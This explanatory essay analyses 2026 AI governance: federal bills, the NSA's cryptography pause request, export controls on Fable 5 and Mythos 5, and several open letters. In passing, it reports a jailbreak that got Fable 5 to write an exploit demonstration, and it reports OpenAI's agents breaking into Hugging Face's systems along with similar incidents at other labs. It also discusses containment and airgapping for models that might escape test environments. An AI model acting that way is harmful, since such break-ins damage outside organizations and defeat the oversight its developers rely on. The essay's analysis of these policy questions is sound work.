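The case for a statutory regulator is that it can apply the same published rule to every company, demand access and give reasons that a court can review. Critics can fairly object that a new agency would have to compete with AI companies for expert staff and that legislation changes slowly.

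Three federal proposals, none of which had become law by December 4, would create such a regulator within the Commerce Department. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

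The choice between requiring approval for every model and giving the regulator only a power to block matters most when the regulator is slow or short of staff. An overworked agency that can only block models will let some dangerous ones through, because a model is released unless the agency acts. If every model needs approval, the same agency will delay safe models. Approval makes more sense for models whose release nobody can reverse, such as open-weight ones, while a power to block may be enough for a closed model that the developer can withdraw.

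Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would regulate much of what happens inside AI companies. It would place government evaluators there with the legal standing that METR lacks, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. These measures address the danger of models that companies use but never release. However, most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. If the time horizons that METR measures kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would be 32 times as long by then.

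### Dividing the work

The table compares the candidates on the evidence so far.

| | Expertise | Access | Conflict of interest | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Best on its own model | Complete | Pays for a strict decision | Can act the same day | Mostly to its own board |
| Outside evaluator | Strong on testing, with few staff | Whatever the company grants | Social ties, and needs the company's goodwill | Weeks to months | Its published reports |
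| Security agency | Best on attackers | Voluntary under the June order | May want to use what it finds | Up to 30 days under the order | Weak, because its tests are secret |
| Regulator under statute | Has to recruit it | Can demand it | Little commercial interest, but open to political pressure | Slow to set up | Published rules, courts and legislators |

Several candidates can share the work. The developer is best placed to run the tests, an embedded evaluator can check them, and a security agency can explain what attackers would gain. A regulator should make the final release decision under a published rule, because it is the only candidate whose mistakes a company or the public could challenge in court. The developer should still be free to stop earlier on its own.

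Adding reviewers can catch more dangerous models, but it can also hold up more safe ones. Suppose a model needs approval from two reviewers, who each miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly object to 10% of safe ones. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of dangerous models get through, but 19% of safe models are held up. If the second reviewer relies on the first one's data, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the share of dangerous models that get through could rise to nearly 20%. METR depended on OpenAI's scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, so this concern is real, and it is the best reason to guarantee evaluators their own access.

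### When the danger is a finding

In early December, a dispute arose over cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages, payments and passwords. Anthropic and OpenAI had told the US government about weaknesses they had found. According to a New York Times report summarized in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the NSA asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

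On December 5, the companies published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which announced no pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

Restricting a finding and restricting a model are different measures, and neither can replace the other. A finding may fit on a few pages and be usable without any AI, so one leak can undo the restriction. But only a few people need to know it while others prepare a repair. Restricting a model prevents users from making many findings that nobody has listed yet, but it also prevents all the harmless work they would have done with it. If Anthropic withdrew a model, a leaked attack would still work, and if it kept the attack secret, someone could still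 rediscover it with another company's model.

The NSA reportedly asked for a pause in the research itself, which is broader than either. A pause would prevent new dangerous findings at the two companies, but it would also delay the discovery of weaknesses that others may already be exploiting. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, arguing that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026).

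The chance that someone else will find the same weakness is easy to underestimate. If five other groups each have an independent 10% chance of finding it within six months, the probability that at least one succeeds is 41%. This supports Goldwasser's view that the time is better spent on finding weaknesses and replacing what is broken. It also supports a short period of secrecy, because a new encryption method can take years to reach every device that needs it, and publishing an attack immediately would leave most of those devices exposed.

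The NSA is better qualified than any other government body to judge how serious the weaknesses are, but its conflict of interest is also greatest here, because part of its work is breaking codes. The June order doesn't settle who should decide. Its threshold applies to models and its clearinghouse handles software vulnerabilities, whereas a weakness in a mathematical method may affect thousands of products, with no single owner to repair it. The companies also have a conflict, because they would lose a research lead if they paused. A small panel of independent cryptographers with access to the findings could tell the public whether "no immediate threat" is accurate without revealing how the attacks work.

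## What open letters asked for and what followed

Most security researchers and AI scientists have no formal say in decisions to restrict a model, so some write open letters. At least four letters relevant to capability thresholds appeared between June and October 2026, and their signatories asked for quite different things.

### Two precedents

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model, so the request amounted to a capability threshold. But the letter did not define "powerful", so it arguably covered even a model that surpassed GPT-4 only at translating poetry. *Coordinated Pausing* notes that calls for a moratorium at that time were not linked to tests for dangerous capabilities.

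The letter got a lot of attention, but according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, it had no impact on the industry's pace. In April 2023, Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but he also criticized the letter, so the company was probably following its own schedule.

In 2024, experts wrote opposing letters about SB 1047, a California bill on safety testing. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, supported the bill. Researchers at the University of California and elsewhere opposed it, partly because they feared it would discourage open-weight releases. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that the threshold depended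 on size and cost, and said a smaller, specialized model could be just as dangerous.

The opponents got the veto they wanted, but technology companies and several members of Congress had also pressed for it, so the academics' letter may have made little difference. Newsom then asked Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had criticized the bill, to help lead a group advising on what should replace it. The group's report informed SB 53, which California passed in 2025.

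### The letter of June 14

Two days after the export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Alex Stamos and other security leaders published an open letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", asking Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the order on both models.

The signatories had some experience to support their claim that other models could do the same things. According to *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic* (Ortutay, 2026), many of them regularly used other models for security audits. They wrote that the jailbreak had only enabled secure code review, which they did not consider an offensive ability. This mostly matches Moussouris's account of the research, although Fable 5 had also written one demonstration of an exploit. But Moussouris thought she was the only outside expert who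 had read the paper, so nearly all the other signatories must have relied on someone else's description, and they were less well placed to judge the jailbreak than to judge other models.

The letter also set out four conditions for future regulation, which Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* and SC Media summarize. Officials should:

- base rules on scientific evidence, with advice from industry and academia
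- make them through a democratic process
- enforce them fairly and transparently, with time for companies to fix problems
- restrict models only to the "minimal extent necessary" for public safety.

The June order fell short of these conditions because it took effect immediately and came without a detailed public explanation. The government could answer the condition on time to fix problems by saying that it had first asked Anthropic for a fix, as Sacks said. But the first three conditions concern procedure, and the fourth doesn't specify how much restriction safety requires, so officials could hold hearings, publish their evidence, give 90 days' notice and still ban Fable 5. The signatories named no capability threshold and argued only that code review falls below any sensible one.

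Axios counted more than 40 signatories on the first evening, Ortutay reported more than 100 the next day, and SC Media later found 126, including 21 chief executives. Three were executives at the security company Sophos and two were at Socket, so there were fewer independent organizations than names.

Many of the best-known signatories had a commercial interest in the outcome. Stamos is chief product officer at Corridor, which sells security tools for AI-assisted coding. Sophos, Socket, Veracode and VulnCheck also sell security products or data, and companies like these want dependable access to the best models. However, security companies usually sell more when customers are worried, so a letter that played down a threat could also hurt their sales. Abhishek Arya, a principal engineer at Google, also signed. Google competes with Anthropic but has also invested in it, so his signature is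 not clearly against his employer's interest.

### Whether the letter contradicts itself

Zack Korman, cofounder of the AI security start-up Embroidery, said that the letter's statements "contradict each other". He was probably referring to the claims that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at security work and that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Both could be true if the models were the best by only a small margin.

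Defenders and attackers both benefit from Fable 5's advantage over the next-best model at finding flaws. This is a problem for the signatories, whose argument depended on the order hurting defenders a lot and access helping attackers only a little. If the next-best model finds 95 of every 100 flaws that Fable 5 finds, the order hurts defenders little, and access would help attackers little. If it finds only 50, both effects are large.

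Safeguards could produce that combination if they let defenders review code but stopped attackers from building exploits. The signatories wrote that Fable 5's protections were aggressive and that security people had joked about them on launch day, which suggests that the protections also got in defenders' way. Sudden disruption doesn't explain a large loss either, because the public had had Fable 5 for only three days. The letter is therefore consistent only if the safeguards worked well, which officials doubted.

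The description of the Mythos models is harder to defend. Stamos himself said that only they could carry out fully autonomous attacks, and if so, they were uniquely good at one important part of exploitation. Korman was also right that Project Glasswing's exclusivity would keep Mythos's abilities from most defenders even if the government lifted the order. The best model most defenders had lost was therefore Fable 5.

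Davi Ottenheimer criticised some signatories, saying they were playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat. A change of position doesn't show which position was right, and someone could reasonably fear Mythos 5 without safeguards but not Fable 5 with them. The change still weakens those signatures as evidence, because their value depends on readers trusting the signatories' judgement.

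### Pacing the Frontier

On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

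The AI staff who signed the statement wanted the option to slow down later. Stan (2026) stresses in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they were not calling for a stop. They named automated AI research as the ability that worried them, but did not say how advanced it should be before anyone used the option. OpenAI came slightly closer to naming a threshold when it endorsed the statement. It wrote that AI might one day speed up frontier development so much that the world would need to pace it, but gave no figure (quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

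Leaving out a threshold made it easier for people with different views to sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories disagree. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, might soon be urgent. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed, and hoped companies would voluntarily start designing the mechanisms.

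In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list on the first day. Of the 1,134 signatories, 533 worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google and 62 for Meta. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement, so it should not be read as a staff protest against their employers. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

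These companies have a commercial interest as well as inside knowledge. A company loses much less by slowing down if its rivals have to slow down too, and a limit on all frontier development could also protect the leaders from newcomers. But a company that only wanted to win would be unlikely to ask for limits on its own main activity.

Less than seven weeks later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the improvement of their models now, partly because AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer.

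Another open letter that summer came closer to the opposite side of the debate. In passages quoted by Willison (2026), the letter defended open-weight models and argued that relying on a few closed ones creates single points of failure. Willison connected this to what had happened to Fable 5.

### The industry letter on cyber defence

On August 27, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and more than 100 other organizations warned in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* that AI-enabled cyberattacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated within months. They asked every organization to make cyber defence an immediate priority, governments to fund essential services that lack staff or money, and AI companies to provide access, funding and hands-on help.

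The signatories wanted governments to expand trusted access programmes faster, and did not ask for a new restriction. Their request assumes that some abilities should go only to vetted users, but the text does not identify those abilities or name a capability threshold.

More than 150 organizations had joined OpenAI in signing the letter by the time TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* appeared. One was Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents had broken into in July. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* notes that OpenAI had admitted the day before that it could have reacted sooner to prevent that incident.

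SiliconANGLE reported that most of the security vendors on the list already sold AI security products, and quoted a critic who compared the timing to "an arsonist selling fire extinguishers." The comparison is partly fair, since OpenAI was releasing increasingly capable models while recommending the kind of help it offered through Daybreak. But the advice is sound regardless of who profits from it. In June, the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, had also concluded that society needed better security practices and software, and faster responses. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) summarizes their findings.

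### The October call to disconnect models

The Hugging Face break-in was not the only one of its kind. Landymore (2026), in *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control*, writes that Anthropic, Meta and Google later reported similar incidents. On October 13, Hinton, Bengio and some 400 other scientists responded with *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). They made three recommendations:

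- Organizations that develop, deploy or test "cyber-capable" models should contain them securely, and at first disconnect them from the internet by default. This is called airgapping.
- An international body should standardize methods of containment that allow more access than an airgap, and should keep a record of failures.
- Organizations should have to report security incidents that involve a containment failure, and the public should eventually learn about them.

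The first recommendation comes closer to a capability threshold than anything in the June, July or August letters, because it links a type of ability to a specific consequence, tighter containment. Containment limits what the model can reach before it limits who may use it. But the signatories didn't define "cyber-capable". The term could include even the small models that recognized a FreeBSD flaw in AISLE's test, or only models that can break out of a test environment.

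Airgapping is a sensible default for dangerous tests, since a model with no internet connection can't easily attack an outside company. It is much less practical for deployed models, because a public chatbot has to be online. The signatories seem to have recognized this, since they described airgapping as a short-term measure and accepted that some models would stay connected, with limits on what those models could do.

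Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, refused to sign and blamed the incidents on ordinary mistakes by developers, according to Вильтовский in *«Крёстные отцы ИИ» и 400 учёных потребовали запереть мощные нейросети в «песочницах»*. The signatories had partly conceded this, writing that the incidents could be seen as a lapse in standard security practice. If LeCun is right, better containment is still the obvious remedy, but the case for more research into the models' goals is weaker.

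### What would show that a letter changed policy

The best evidence that a letter influenced a decision would be a statement to that effect by the responsible officials. Unusual wording from the letter in the final rule would also be good evidence. Timing alone is weak evidence, because people tend to write letters when decision-makers are already under pressure. In each case, it matters whether something else would have led to the same result.

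In the June case, the government lifted the last controls 16 days after the letter and 18 days after the order, so the letter could have influenced the decision. But on June 13, the day before the letter, Sacks had already written that the administration wanted to lift the order once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. Anthropic then largely fixed it with its new classifier and made further commitments to officials. Sacks's condition therefore explains the outcome at least as well as the letter does.

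The terms also differ from what the signatories wanted. They had argued that code review was harmless, yet the new classifier blocked the technique and interrupted ordinary coding more often. Anthropic worked out the solution privately with officials, without the democratic rule-making the letter called for.

Relations between Anthropic and the White House could also have played a part. An industry source quoted by Defense One said many people were watching to see whether the two could "establish a better rapport". The source also described unease about the government using export controls to gain leverage over AI companies.

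The timing is only weak evidence that the letter influenced officials, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone thought the letter had a 30% chance of influencing officials, and that the controls had a 75% chance of ending within three weeks if it did and a 60% chance if it didn't. If the controls then ended in that time, their estimate that the letter had influenced officials should rise only to about 35%. The letter could still have helped officials who already wanted to end the controls, but that kind of influence leaves little evidence. The day after publication, the Commerce Department had not responded to Ortutay's request for comment. A later statement by Lutnick or Cairncross crediting the letter would be much stronger evidence than the timing.

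The table applies the same test to all four.

| Letter | What followed | Evidence of a link | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| June, Fable 5 | The controls ended | Timing | The new classifier, Anthropic's commitments, better relations |
| July, pacing | Lawmakers took up the idea | Citation by name, similar wording | Lobbying by companies, alarm about the summer's incidents |
| August, cyber defence | OpenAI committed $1 billion to frontline defenders | Timing | OpenAI published the letter and already ran Daybreak |
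| October, containment | Canada was considering an international board | None, since the idea came first | Alarm about the same incidents |

The July statement's influence is the easiest to trace. On August 4, Congressman Josh Gottheimer cited it by name and supported its request (Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*). In September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called for coordinated initiatives to "pace the frontier of AI development", in a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). The shared phrase suggests that the July statement influenced how they described the problem, but it doesn't show that the statement changed their minds, because they had already been working on AI safety laws.

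The federal government was less receptive to slowing down. In September, Trump said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, while Beijing dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Both were responding to the chief executives' demands to slow down, which went beyond the July request. Also in September, Amodei and Altman signed Trump's "Accord on Super Intelligence", which committed them to some safer practices. Landymore attributes this to the hacking incidents and a former Anthropic employee's public warnings. Altman had also discussed the need to slow down directly with White House officials.

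Riehl (2026), in BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, suggests that the solution proposed in the October letter may already be in the works, because Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had proposed an international "technology stability board" with a role in incident reporting. Solomon raised the idea about two weeks before the letter, so if Canada now helps create such a board, the letter could have helped the effort but could not have started it.

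### What a signature count can show

A list of signatures shows how many people agreed to a text, but not how many saw it and declined. In July, 533 Anthropic employees signed on the first day. If the company had 5,000 employees, that would be about 11%, but the other 89% did not necessarily disagree. Some would have been on holiday or disliked one sentence, and some might not have wanted to sign publicly. About a quarter of all July signatories were listed anonymously.

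Signature counts also depend on publicity and on who knows the organizers. The rise from 40 to 126 names in June shows that the letter was spreading, but it doesn't show that security experts were changing their minds. Nearly 70 of the 420 October signatories, about one in six, were Canadian. David Lie of the University of Toronto told BetaKit that "we drafted this letter", so the organizers' contacts probably account for part of that share.

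Some organizers check names more carefully than others. In 2023, LeCun's name briefly appeared on the pause letter although he had not signed it. OpenAI approved each organization before adding it to the August list.

A very long list of signatories may also be better evidence of public concern than of what specialists think. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Prince Harry and the entrepreneur Richard Branson also signed.

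The 2026 letters mostly came from different groups, namely security executives, AI company staff, organizations and academics. No named person seems to have signed both the June letter and the July statement, and none of the first 119 people on October's alphabetical list seems to have signed in July. There was more overlap among organizations. An Adobe vice-president signed in June, and Adobe itself signed in August, according to DW. A Google engineer signed in June, 191 Google employees signed in July, and the company signed in August.

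The letters came from different groups and addressed different questions, so they don't show that experts reversed their position between June and October. Someone could consistently want the public to have Fable 5, governments to prepare for a slowdown in AI research, hospitals to get help with security, and developers to disconnect dangerous models during tests. In April, for example, Lie and Bruce Schneier argued that more academics should have access to Mythos Preview, and in October Lie supported stricter containment.

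A signature count can still show that a view has support among people who know the subject. After June, nobody could claim that all serious security experts considered Fable 5 too dangerous to release. The names are most informative when the signers take an unexpected position. It is more surprising when chief scientists ask for a way to slow their own field than when security vendors ask for wider access to security tools.

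A survey measures opinion better than an open letter because it records disagreement and shows how many people didn't answer. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a 2023 survey in which 98% of 51 experts agreed that leading AI laboratories should test their models for dangerous capabilities, and 93% wanted laboratories to pause development if they detected "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. The researchers had invited 92 people, so even if everyone who didn't reply opposed such a pause, about half of those invited supported it.

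That survey is small and more than three years old, and the people who chose the 92 experts may have favoured those already worried about safety. Its wording also doesn't capture the main disagreement, since someone who thinks Fable 5 crossed the line and someone who thinks no current model comes close could both agree to a pause at "sufficiently dangerous". In interviews with Field and colleagues, AI researchers were split over specific red lines.
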